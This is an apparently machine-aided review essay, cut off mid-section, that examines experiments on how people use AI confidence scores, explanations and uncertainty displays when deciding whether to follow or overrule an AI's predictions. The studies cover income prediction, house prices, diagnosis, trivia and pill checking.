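In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what people draw on when they overrule an AI. Participants thought aloud through two prediction tasks, and the researchers compared cases where a participant's own answer agreed with the AI's to cases where it didn't. The AI's predictions came with explanations, some showing how much each feature of the case had counted towards the prediction and others showing similar cases.

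The researchers identified intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI's limitations in the transcripts. In the house example, an intuition about the outcome would be that a house like this must cost more than the AI predicts. An intuition about the features would be that a fireplace can't matter as much as the explanation suggests. An intuition about the AI's limitations might be that the model lacks the information that the street floods. Any of these can lead a person to override the prediction.

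"Intuition" here covers beliefs that come from knowledge and experience as well as quick impressions, so it isn't the same as Type 1 thinking. To object that the AI gives the fireplace too much weight, a person has to keep the explanation in mind and compare it with what they know about houses. That is analytical reasoning by Evans and Stanovich's definition, because it depends on working memory. An intuition about the outcome is more likely to be a heuristic, because it can supply an answer before the person has looked at the AI's reasons. Intuitions about limitations can be analytical, as when a person says of a particular house, "It can't know about the flooding," or heuristic, as when they reject every valuation because "computers don't understand houses."

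People also raise the AI's limitations outside the laboratory. *Communicating uncertainty to non experts* (Reiter, 2024) describes feedback from users of OPIS, a tool that predicts a patient's chance of success with IVF. Many wanted to know whether they could trust a prediction that left out health information they thought was relevant, such as smoking or a high body mass index. This is a good analytical question because it compares what the model used with what users know about their own case. But they can't answer it from the displayed probability. Reiter points out that the answer depends on the data set behind the tool, which comes from the UK's fertility regulator and which few patients will know anything about.

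Chen and colleagues found that their feature-based explanations increased overreliance and didn't improve decisions, and that people made better decisions with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. A person who sees a list of weighted features may find it plausible and stop there. Similar cases give them something to compare with their own impression.

A confidence score contains no information about the house, so people might just take it as permission to follow an intuition they already had about the outcome. Chen and colleagues studied explanations, so their transcripts don't establish how common that is. Based on those transcripts, though, researchers studying uncertainty displays could check in their own transcripts whether people mention the features of the case after they mention the score or go straight to their own answer.

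### Working out the uncertainty from the evidence

A system can also leave out the score and show people the evidence, so they can judge the uncertainty themselves. Le and colleagues (2024) tried this in *From Evidence to Decision* by having people sort houses into low, medium and high price ranges. Each house had six features. One house was 44 years old, with a poor kitchen and a middling location, but it also had a fireplace, central air conditioning and fairly good construction.

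The system described the evidence by its weight. For a feature $e$ and a hypothesis $h$, such as "the price is low", the usual definition is

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, a poor kitchen is four times as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, so its weight for "low" is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. Central air conditioning is half as common among low-priced houses, so its weight is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.7$. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, their weights add up to about 0.7, so the pair still favours a low price, but less strongly than the kitchen alone.

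Le and colleagues compared three ways of using this evidence. In the first, people saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it. In the second, they saw the same evidence without the prediction. In the third, they picked a price range from a menu to see the evidence for and against it, and could then check the other ranges. For the 44-year-old house, the evidence for "low" was its age, location and kitchen, and the evidence against it was the construction, fireplace and air conditioning.

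In written comments, people described how they had used the evidence and their own intuitions. With the menu, they inferred uncertainty from the balance of the evidence. The case is fairly clear if most of the evidence supports one price range and counts against the others, but close if "low" and "medium" each have something for and against them. People have to look at the features of the house to judge this, whereas they can read "60%" without looking at the house.

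People could still take shortcuts here. The display coloured positive weights blue and negative ones red, so someone could choose the range with the most blue without thinking about kitchens or air conditioning. The researchers' code for "using evidence" covered any use of the system's explanation to support a decision, so it didn't distinguish careful use from casual use.

The choice of questions makes the comments more informative. The researchers used 12 questions, three for each combination of a right or wrong model prediction and high or low uncertainty. They measured uncertainty with an entropy score, which is close to zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one answer, and counted scores below 0.3 as low and above 0.7 as high. They didn't tell participants which kind of question they were looking at. People who go by how clear the evidence seems will have the most trouble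 when the model is wrong with low uncertainty. To get those questions right, they need a reason other than the model's confidence, and their written comments may show what it was.

### When people puzzle over the display

Professionals might do better with uncertainty information because they know the cases. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that experts helped design and then tested in interviews and think-aloud sessions. The prototype showed a forecast's uncertainty and explained the AI's advice. The researchers wanted to know whether people understood the uncertainty display and whether it affected their confidence in their decisions.

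The researchers coded 44 remarks about the uncertainty information or the explanation of how to read it, and only five were positive. People remained confused even though the prototype included a note on how to read the display. One participant asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?" Because one puzzled person can make several remarks, we can't infer from these counts what share of the experts misunderstood.

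The participant's question resembles a mistake that *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* calls the deterministic construal error, in which people take a picture of uncertainty to show some definite quantity. For example, someone may read the top and bottom of a temperature forecast's range as the day's high and the night's low. A scheduler who makes this kind of mistake could think carefully about the display and still learn nothing about how far to trust the forecast.

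Confusion about the display complicates the claim that uncertainty information makes people slow down and think. A confused person also slows down, asks questions and tries out interpretations, and a transcript full of such remarks can look analytical. To tell confusion from analysis, researchers have to code remarks about the display ("is that a range or a score?") separately from remarks about the case ("we always need more staff in that week").

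In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, one group saw uncertainty marked word by word in the AI's reply. Some of them called the marks an "attention guide" that helped them find what needed checking, while others called the same marks "visual noise". Some participants in the experiment also said that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers", which made them less willing to rely on that certainty. They must have judged the answers themselves to notice this, so the people who trusted the display least may have been among those who reasoned more carefully.

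Of the people who saw uncertainty information, 21 did nothing with it and did not check the AI's replies. Twelve of them saw it for individual relations within the reply, five for the reply as a whole, and four for single words. If the groups were equal in size, that is about one in seven. At that rate, a study with 17 participants would include two or three such people.

There is some evidence that people can value an uncertainty display because it saves them thought. *UncertaintyVis* (2026) tested a tool that turns uncertain statements in a text into charts. One participant preferred charts because they put the information on the screen, "so you don't have to process in your head". Another disliked converting between formats and would rather read "20%" than "one in ten". Three quarters of participants gave the charts one of the two highest ratings for overall preference. These participants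 were reading reports, and the effort they saved was the effort of understanding the wording, so the results don't contradict Prabhudesai and colleagues. Participants might or might not have used the saved effort to think about the content. But the results do mean that uncertainty information doesn't slow everyone down.

### Does talking make people more analytical?

Thinking aloud may make people reason more analytically than they otherwise would, so think-aloud studies may find analytical reasoning partly because they cause it. Chen and colleagues suspect that people who aren't thinking aloud pay less attention to explanations, especially when little is at stake, and that some of the effects in their own study would then disappear. Le and colleagues kept written comments out of their main experiment because asking people to explain themselves forces them to engage with the case, which could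 have changed the choices being measured.

The classic defence of verbal reports comes from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and the later book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can report what they are currently attending to, because it is already in working memory. Saying a thought aloud doesn't change which thought comes next, though it takes extra time if the thought is an image that has to be put into words. But asking people to explain a choice can change it, because they have to look for connections they might never have considered. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended that researchers only ask people to say what they are thinking, and remind them to keep talking when they fall silent.

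In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this defence in a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who talked while they worked with people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking slowed people down. Simply thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well they performed, but describing or explaining their thoughts improved their performance.

These results support Chen and colleagues' method more than their own caution suggests, provided their participants were only asked to voice their thoughts. They also support Le and colleagues' decision to collect explanations separately. In the 1988 study, the researchers had physicians think aloud but also cross-examined them, and that questioning may have prompted reasons that played no part in the original decision.

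The defence is weaker for AI advice in some respects. Many of the tasks in this literature are puzzles, on which people can't get far without thinking. With an AI prediction, they can just accept the answer, though having to talk may make that feel inadequate. Think-aloud studies are also poorly suited to testing whether a display slows people down, because talking itself takes time. A confidence score gives people one more thing to talk about, so they could take longer without thinking any harder about the case.

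Prabhudesai and colleagues can partly answer the objection. Their participants thought aloud both with and without the uncertainty information, so talking alone can't explain why they seemed more analytical with it. A later study from the same laboratory, *Here the GPT made a choice, and every choice can be biased* (Prabhudesai, Kasi and colleagues, 2025), supports this. In it, 47 students evaluated a language model provided by their university, first by themselves and then with a structured exercise. Students without basic knowledge of AI struggled to assess the model's biases by themselves, even though they were thinking aloud, and became more focused with the exercise. Practice could explain some of that change, because the guided part always came last, but talking evidently wasn't enough to make them analytical.

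It remains possible that talking and the display have an effect together that neither has alone. A silent person might glance at "60%" and move on, while someone who is thinking aloud reads it out and then feels they ought to respond to it. Four groups would be enough to test this: talking and silent, each with and without the display. Silent people leave no transcript, so the outcome has to be something that everyone produces, such as the share of the AI's errors they catch. Suppose the display raised that share from 40% to 60% among people who talked, but only from 40% to 45% among people who didn't. Then

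$$(60 - 40) - (45 - 40) = 15$$

percentage points of the improvement would depend on talking, and a think-aloud study would badly overstate what the display does for someone working quietly at a desk.

Ericsson and Simon's argument also explains why people may have nothing to report about an intuition. If people can report only what is in working memory, thinking aloud is much better at detecting analytical reasoning than heuristic reasoning, and people probably use confidence scores heuristically more often than transcripts show.

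### Asking people afterwards

Interviews and questionnaires don't interrupt the decision, but they depend on memory and on people's theories about themselves. In a well-known demonstration from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Similarly, someone who says in an interview that a confidence score made them more careful could be reporting the effect they would expect it to have. Thinking aloud has the same problem to some extent, whenever people explain what caused their thoughts as well as reporting them.

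The wording of an interview question can also affect how analytical the answer is. Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, compared asking people to state their uncertainty in numbers with asking them to state it in words. Verbal answers better predicted which options people preferred and what they intended to do. The researchers suggest that numbers prompt deliberate, rule-based reasoning, while words allow more intuitive thinking. An interviewer who asks "how sure were you, from 0 to 100%?" may therefore get an answer that is more analytical than the decision was. If the researchers are right, there may also be a small reason to expect a displayed percentage to prompt more deliberation than a phrase such as "fairly likely", though answering with a number is different from reading one.

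People's opinions of a system also don't reliably predict how well they decide with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports this mismatch and describes a think-aloud study that explored the reasons. Participants worked with two AIs that explained their recommendations differently, then discussed which they preferred and why they did or didn't trust them.

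*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar mismatch when the AI expresses uncertainty. In the study, 210 people decided turn by turn whether to accept an AI's placements in a shared task. They decided best when the AI hedged or when they could see the board themselves, but they also found the work least smooth in those conditions. With generic messages, they approved nearly everything, found the collaboration most fluent, and rated the AI 4.08 out of 5 for understanding, compared with 3.24 when it hedged. A company that chose its uncertainty display by asking users which version was easiest to work with could choose the one that made them check the least.

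## What people choose: experiments on following or rejecting the AI

Many researchers study people's choices instead of their opinions. In a typical experiment, they show a confidence score to some people and hide it from others, then compare how often each group follows the AI and how often each group makes the right choice.

### Switching follows the score

Many later experiments build on one in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), in which 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Next to each fact was how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. For executives and managers, it was five. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, gaining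 five cents for a correct final answer and losing two for a wrong one.

For each case, participants gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, and then chose between their answer and the AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people. The researchers checked that the scores were well calibrated. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more low-confidence predictions than usual and the AI's accuracy fell from 84% to 75%.

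When participants disagreed with the AI and couldn't see its confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Participants who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%. Scores between 50% and 80% made little difference, though people seemed slightly less willing to switch when the score was below 60%.

The score therefore changed which predictions people followed but did not make their final answers significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time before seeing anything from the AI.

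Half of the participants decided whether to hand each case to the AI without seeing its prediction. When the score was high, those of them who saw it handed over more cases, much as the other half switched more often. Participants who hadn't seen the prediction couldn't have been checking it for mistakes.

The experiment can't show how people reason by default, because everyone had to judge first and wait ten seconds before submitting a prediction. Other researchers use such requirements deliberately to make people think. The program also recorded a participant's answer as final when it matched a prediction on the screen, so a low score could never lead anyone to reconsider an answer they shared with the AI, which is one of the most useful effects it might have.

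### A rule that produces the same choices

A participant who follows the AI whenever its score is 80% or above, and otherwise keeps their own answer, will switch on every disagreement in the top two bands and on none in the bottom three, without looking at the person's age or job again. A group of such participants can also produce a gradual rise in switching if their cutoffs differ. In a group of ten, if one person starts following the AI at 60%, two more at 70%, four more at 80% and the last three at 90%, the share who switch goes from 0% in the lowest band to 10%, 30%, 70% and 100%.

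Someone who analyzes each case carefully could produce a similar pattern. Calibrated predictions marked 90% are right more often than those marked 60%, so a person who reworked every case where they disagreed with the AI would probably side with it more often at 90%. We therefore can't tell from choices that follow the score whether people are analyzing the cases or using a new heuristic.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' other results make the heuristic explanation more likely. Participants who saw no confidence score had the same facts about each person, but their switching did not follow the AI's confidence, so whatever thinking they did wasn't enough to tell its strong predictions from its weak ones. Participants who saw the score but not the prediction responded to the score in the same way as those who saw both, which would be odd if the score worked by making people think harder.

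In a follow-up, nine people saw a chart of how much each fact had counted towards the prediction. When the facts pointed in different directions, the bars were more evenly balanced, so a patient reader could have worked out roughly how sure the AI was. But they switched about equally often however sure the AI was. Nine is a very small group, though the main experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions.

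A better test would use many predictions with the same score. Suppose that among predictions marked 60%, people who can't see the score accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If showing the score only lowers their trust, both figures should fall by about the same amount, perhaps to 55% and 35%. If it makes them examine the cases, the gap between the figures should widen, perhaps to 60% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared final accuracy across the five bands. They found no significant evidence that the score helped more in some bands than in others.

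### When following the score improves accuracy

Zhang and colleagues had expected better-directed trust to produce better decisions, and they called the result puzzling. An example with invented figures makes it less puzzling. Suppose half the AI's predictions are high-confidence and half are low-confidence, and the AI is right on 95% of the first kind and 55% of the second. A person working alone is right on 80% and 50% of the same cases. Overall accuracy is then 75% for the AI and 65% for the person, as in the experiment.

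| What the person does | Right on high-confidence cases | Right on low-confidence cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Follows the AI on half of all disagreements, at random | 87.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Follows the AI only at high confidence | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Always follows the AI | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Follows the AI only at high confidence, and is right on 65% of low-confidence cases | 95% | 65% | 80% |

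A person who uses the score as intended gets 72.5% of cases right, which is worse than copying every prediction. On the doubtful cases, they rely on their own judgement, which is right 50% of the time, instead of the AI, which is right 55% of the time. If their own judgement were right on 65% of those cases, they would get 80% right overall.

In general, if a share $w$ of the cases are high-confidence, the difference between the rule and the AI alone is

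$$(1-w)(h_L - a_L),$$

where $h_L$ and $a_L$ are the person's and the AI's accuracy on low-confidence cases. The rule beats the AI only if the person is better than the AI at the cases the AI finds hard. Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the AI in every band, although the gap was smaller in the low ones.

The small differences in the table may also explain why the score had no detectable effect. Someone without a score who follows the AI on a random half of disagreements gets 70%, only 2.5 points less than someone who follows the rule. An experiment with 72 people could easily miss a gain that small. If people without a score already followed the AI on 80% of disagreements, they would get 73%, and they would do slightly worse by switching to the rule.

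Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI and telling those participants they had done so. This made no significant difference to how often participants relied on the AI. The AI was almost as accurate without marital status (83% instead of 84% on ordinary cases), so knowing it gave participants little opportunity to correct the AI.

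Analysis could raise a person's accuracy on the doubtful cases from 50% to 65%, but so could prior knowledge. So even a person who beats the AI may have only followed a threshold and trusted a well-informed hunch.

### Experiments in which uncertainty information helped

In a larger experiment, reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) found a benefit from showing the AI's uncertainty. Their 445 participants judged incomes, credit risks or whether students would pass a course. Some saw no AI prediction, some saw a prediction, and some saw a prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Nobody had to give their own answer before seeing the prediction.

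Seeing the AI's prediction alone greatly improved people's accuracy. Adding uncertainty information improved it slightly more, though this extra gain was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$), and did not significantly change response times. People's confidence in their own answers also best predicted their accuracy when they could see the uncertainty.

The quality of the uncertainty information may have mattered. To estimate the AI's uncertainty, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the AI's probabilities varied. They then checked the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. This check requires the true answers, which a bank doesn't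 have when a new customer applies for a loan. The researchers acknowledge that poorer estimates may not help people in the same way.

Showing uncertainty could have improved participants' accuracy just by making them copy the AI more often, so the gain doesn't show that they examined the cases more closely. Only two of the 150 people who saw predictions alone were more accurate than the AI, compared with seven of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. Everyone else would have done at least as well by copying every prediction. Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's prediction, so we can't count how often they switched.

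Zhang and colleagues had noticed this problem in an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Extra information about the AI made people accept more of its predictions, both right and wrong. People's accuracy improved because most of the predictions were right.

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) examined people's existing knowledge. Its 201 participants identified plants and animals in 32 photographs by choosing from six labels. They first chose without help, then saw the labels ranked by the AI. About half also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label.

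Participants were right 36% of the time before they saw the AI's ranking. They were right 52% of the time after seeing the ranking alone, and 57% after seeing it with probabilities. The AI's first choice was right 59% of the time, so a person could have beaten both groups' averages by always picking it.

Accuracy rose more for plants (from 46% to 53%) than for animals (from 59% to 63%). Participants said they knew less about plants. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the probabilities improved accuracy only for plants. They suggest that people treated the AI as an expert on plants and as a second opinion on animals.

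The idea is plausible, but the evidence that animals were an exception is weak. The statistical model seems to estimate the effect for someone with a knowledge score of zero, but the scale starts at one. The raw four-point difference between the groups is about three standard errors, so the probabilities probably helped with animals too.

The probabilities also affected people's confidence. Without them, people who claimed more knowledge were more confident, although they weren't reliably more accurate. Showing the probabilities raised confidence among people who claimed little knowledge and lowered it among those who claimed a lot, so confidence hardly varied with claimed knowledge. This brought confidence closer to performance, but that could be because people adopted the AI's numbers without studying the photographs.

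Five of the photographs could help separate these possibilities. In each, the correct label came last, with a probability below 1%, so anyone who followed the probabilities would get it wrong, while someone who compared the picture with the labels might get it right. But the main results combine these five with the other photographs.

### Comparing the person's confidence with the AI's

People can also decide whether to follow an AI by how sure they feel of their own judgment. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, had 112 people predict whether someone earned more than $100,000. They chose cases that covered all four combinations of people and the AI being sure or unsure, with each sure about half the cases. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and another also saw its confidence. A third group also saw a measure of the AI's performance on high and low earners, and a fourth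 saw all of this plus explanations.

Accuracy improved most when the person was unsure and the AI was confident. The improvement was significant in three of the four groups, including the one that saw only predictions. That group couldn't see how confident the AI was, so a confidence score can't explain its gain.

The rule "follow the AI when I'm unsure" can explain this result. Suppose a person is right on 55% of the cases they find hard, while the AI is right on 90% of the hard cases it is confident about and 60% of the rest. Always following the AI on hard cases would raise the person's accuracy by 35 percentage points where the AI is confident and by five where it isn't. Papantonis and Belle acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish such a rule from a considered decision to defer.

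Final accuracy offers some support for showing uncertainty. After receiving help, the three groups that saw uncertainty information were significantly more accurate than the AI, which was 75% accurate, while the group that saw only predictions was not. But the two groups with the most information were already more accurate before they received any help on a case, and the AI did not significantly improve their answers. Some of their advantage may therefore not have come from the display.

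The third group also saw the AI's recall, the share of people in a category whom it correctly identifies, and this had a large effect on their choices. When participants were unsure and the AI was confident, those who knew that its recall for low earners was 91% followed its low-salary predictions in 89% of trials, compared with 60% for those who saw only a confidence score. For high-salary predictions, where recall was poor, participants who saw recall followed the AI in 41% of trials, compared with 57% for those who saw only a confidence score.

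This may have been a mistake, because recall isn't the chance that a prediction is right. Suppose an AI correctly labels only 50 of 100 high earners and wrongly labels ten low earners as high earners. Its recall is 50%, but 50 of its 60 high-salary predictions (83%) are right. Someone who reads recall as the chance of being right would reject many good predictions, so more uncertainty information can lead people to use a worse rule.

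Explanations improved people's understanding of the model. When asked which fact had most influenced one prediction, 64% of the people who had seen explanations answered correctly, while nobody in the other groups did. But the people who had seen explanations were no better at spotting wrong predictions on the two questions that tested this.

A person's confidence may not stay independent of the AI's, which is a further problem for any rule that compares the two. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict 40 incomes alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI's average confidence was 80.4%, and it was right 80% of the time. Participants stated their own answer and confidence on each case before seeing the AI's.

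Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's average of 80.4% while they worked with it. The gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations, and most of that change remained when they worked alone again. Their unaided accuracy stayed at about 64%. Most of them had been overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it made their calibration worse. The shift was weaker when participants learned after each question whether they had been right. With that feedback, the gap was not significantly smaller in the last stage than in the first.

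Such a drift could change a choice without any new evidence. For example, someone who is 70% sure of an answer might follow a conflicting AI prediction marked 75%. If working with a confident AI raises their confidence in similar answers to 78%, they might keep their own answer instead, even though it is no more likely to be right. In De Neys's model, their intuition would have grown stronger for reasons unrelated to the case, which would change how much uncertainty they feel and perhaps whether they deliberate.

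In the groups where the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration rejected more correct predictions, accepted fewer wrong ones, and were less accurate overall. These correlations were fairly weak and don't establish that poor calibration caused the errors.

Li and colleagues think people imitate the AI's confidence, as members of human groups imitate one another's. They found that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which is evidence against the idea that having help simply raises confidence. But no comparison group saw the AI's predictions without its confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in people's confidence came from seeing the scores.

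### Do people reject confident accusations?

People don't always trust an AI more when it is more confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked people to judge whether short personal stories, such as accounts of car accidents and surgery, were true. The analysis covered 373 people, who each judged ten stories. Participants and a fictitious AI both gave their verdicts on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

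When the AI rated a story as a lie, participants placed their sliders an average of 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI's. When it rated a story as true, they placed them about five points closer to the deceptive end. Their ratings differed most from the AI's when it was most confident that a story was a lie, whereas Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite.

However, distance from the AI on the slider is different from rejection. A person who always goes half as far as the AI would choose −5 when the AI is at −10, a distance of five points, and −24 when it is at −48, a distance of 24 points. They would be accepting both accusations, the second with more certainty, but this measure would place them much further from the AI on the second. Even someone who ignored the AI and always left the slider at zero would seem to resist confident verdicts more.

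The averages suggest a milder conclusion than the title does. The AI's accusations of lying were spread evenly over five levels of confidence, so they averaged about −25. Participants' answers must therefore have averaged between −5 and −6, which still leans slightly towards judging the stories to be lies. For stories the AI called true, their answers averaged about +20.

People resisted the AI's accusations of lying more than its verdicts of truth, and moving halfway on every story wouldn't produce that difference. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have good reason for suspicion, and are wary of falsely calling someone a liar. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also moved further from its verdicts. Assuming honesty is itself a heuristic, so rejecting the AI doesn't necessarily involve more analysis than accepting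 it.

There is better evidence that participants overrode some correct verdicts. The researchers calculated how likely a randomly chosen true story was to get a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. This probability was 90% for the more accurate AI's ratings but 76% for those of the people it advised, so people's changes made the ratings worse at separating truth from lies. This measure depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't show how many verdicts people reversed.

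The setting may explain some of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues' results. Participants in that study practised on cases with feedback and earned money for accuracy, and predicting a stranger's income didn't involve accusing anyone. Loconte and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy. They also showed everyone the AI's confidence, so their experiment can't show whether people would have followed more accusations without seeing it.

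### When people have other clues

In the income experiment, people without an explanation had only the score to help them judge the AI's prediction. Competitors in a trivia tournament had more information. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced players who formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems over 24 games. On one type of question, the team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving a final answer.

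One of the researchers watched recordings and noted why teams revised their answers. Teams relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, on explanations in 4.4%, and on confidence scores in 2.2%. Players may have noticed a score without mentioning it, so the 2.2% figure could be too low.

The teams had good reason to give the AIs' confidence scores little weight. Different people had built the AIs, and 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. When the players and the AIs disagreed, using the scores to choose an answer worked little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

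These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose scores were well calibrated and came from a single AI. People may rely on a score only when they have no better clue. But Gor and colleagues didn't vary the scores at random, so their results can't show what effect the scores had. A more confident AI may also have written better explanations or had easier questions.

The teams did much better than people in the income experiment. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Even if they had always picked the better of their two AIs' answers, they would have scored only 77.6%. The question writers had deliberately included things that are harder for AIs than for people, so the players could add knowledge the AIs lacked, as in the last row of the table above.

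Sometimes a team clearly considered more than the AIs' confidence scores. In one game, one AI gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80%. The players read both explanations, noticed that the second AI's explanation cited the wording of the question, and switched to its answer, which was right.

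## How long people take and what they check: experiments on effort

Choices alone rarely show whether people examined a case, so researchers also record how long people take, where they look, how hard they find the work and whether they open other sources.

### Slower diagnoses when the AI is unsure

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists. They decided whether ultrasound images of the breast showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They judged ten images alone, then ten with only the AI's diagnosis. For the next ten, the AI also gave a probability for each possible diagnosis. It then added where the tumour seemed to be for another ten, and marked areas of high and low confidence on the last ten. Everyone followed this order. The AI was right about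 81% of the time.

The researchers counted a prediction as low-confidence if its highest probability was below 90%, and compared these predictions with ones shown without probabilities. Clinicians agreed less with low-confidence predictions, by 0.19 points on a five-point scale ($p = 0.005$), and trusted them less, by 0.16 points. They also took longer, with the estimated time rising by about half, from 0.260 to 0.391 (the researchers don't give the unit). High-confidence predictions made no significant difference to agreement, trust or time. Trust in them was 0.10 points higher, which could easily be chance, although the abstract states that they "substantially increased trust".

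Diagnostic accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high-confidence predictions ($p = 0.020$), which the researchers attributed to overreliance. They also report a drop of 8.7 points with low-confidence predictions, but it was far from significant ($p = 0.675$). These figures look like a misprint, because the low- and high-confidence effects on agreement, trust and time were estimated about equally precisely, and with similar precision the larger drop would have the smaller p-value. If the two drops were swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points with high-confidence predictions, rather than 1.5.

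The researchers didn't assign the scores at random, so the longer times may not mean that low scores made clinicians examine the images more carefully. An image that gets a low score, perhaps because the tumour has a blurred edge, may also be hard for a radiologist, who would take longer over it even without seeing the score.

The procedure may also have added time, because clinicians who disagreed with the AI had to enter their own diagnosis and comments in a pop-up window. Suppose this took 20 seconds, and low scores raised the share of disagreements from 20% to 35%. If the timer kept running while the window was open, the average time would rise by $0.15 \times 20 = 3$ seconds even if nobody thought any harder. The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing each image with its score to some clinicians and without it to others, and by stopping the timer before the window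 appeared.

### What extra time can mean

An experiment by Krajbich and colleagues shows that a difference in difficulty can easily be mistaken for a difference in deliberation. Twenty-five people chose repeatedly between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices typically took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. People decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, and the options in this experiment made selfishness attractive, so people chose it 64% of the time. When the researchers compared choices with equally strong preferences, the difference in time disappeared, so the faster selfish choices were not evidence that selfishness is intuitive. In another game, the researchers could reproduce, remove or reverse such a difference by changing the cost of being generous.

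The same could happen with a confidence score. People may hesitate over a doubtful prediction because two answers seem about equally plausible, without looking at the evidence again. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Commentary: Fairness is intuitive*, criticise the same inference in research on fairness. They accept that intuitive decisions may be fast, but point out that a decision can be fast for other reasons.

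Response time is more informative when researchers compare closely matched problems. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer, 2016) compared the Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles with new versions in which the tempting answer was correct. People solved the new versions faster than the originals, as dual-process theories predict.

People can also reason differently without taking measurably longer. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, researchers told some participants to think about their reasons when judging moral dilemmas and others to rely on their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms. They also took somewhat longer on average, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Most of this time difference disappeared once the researchers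 removed 11 people with unusual times, while the difference in judgements remained.

Taking longer does not always help, either. In Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues' *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), 300 people predicted either incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The income cases took 1.6 seconds longer, probably because they listed more facts to read. Slower people were more accurate on the income cases, by about one percentage point for each extra second, but not on the reoffending cases. Even on the income cases, they may have been more accurate because they were more conscientious, not because they took longer.

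It's also unclear how often uncertainty displays slow people down. Marusich and colleagues (445 participants) and Villavicencio and colleagues (192 participants) both found no significant change in the time people took. But an average over all predictions could hide a real change. For example, if people spent four seconds more on doubtful predictions and four seconds less on an equal number of confident ones, their average time would stay the same.

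### Where people look

Eye-tracking can separate time spent looking at the display from time spent looking at the case. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Lester and colleagues (2025) used webcams to track the eyes of 30 pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photo of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photo, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI.

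Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's ticks and crosses, which showed whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and scoring. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities, which the researchers produced by running the AI's network 50 times with random connections switched off. A single green peak meant that the runs agreed and uncertainty was low, while a flat, multicoloured spread meant that uncertainty was high.

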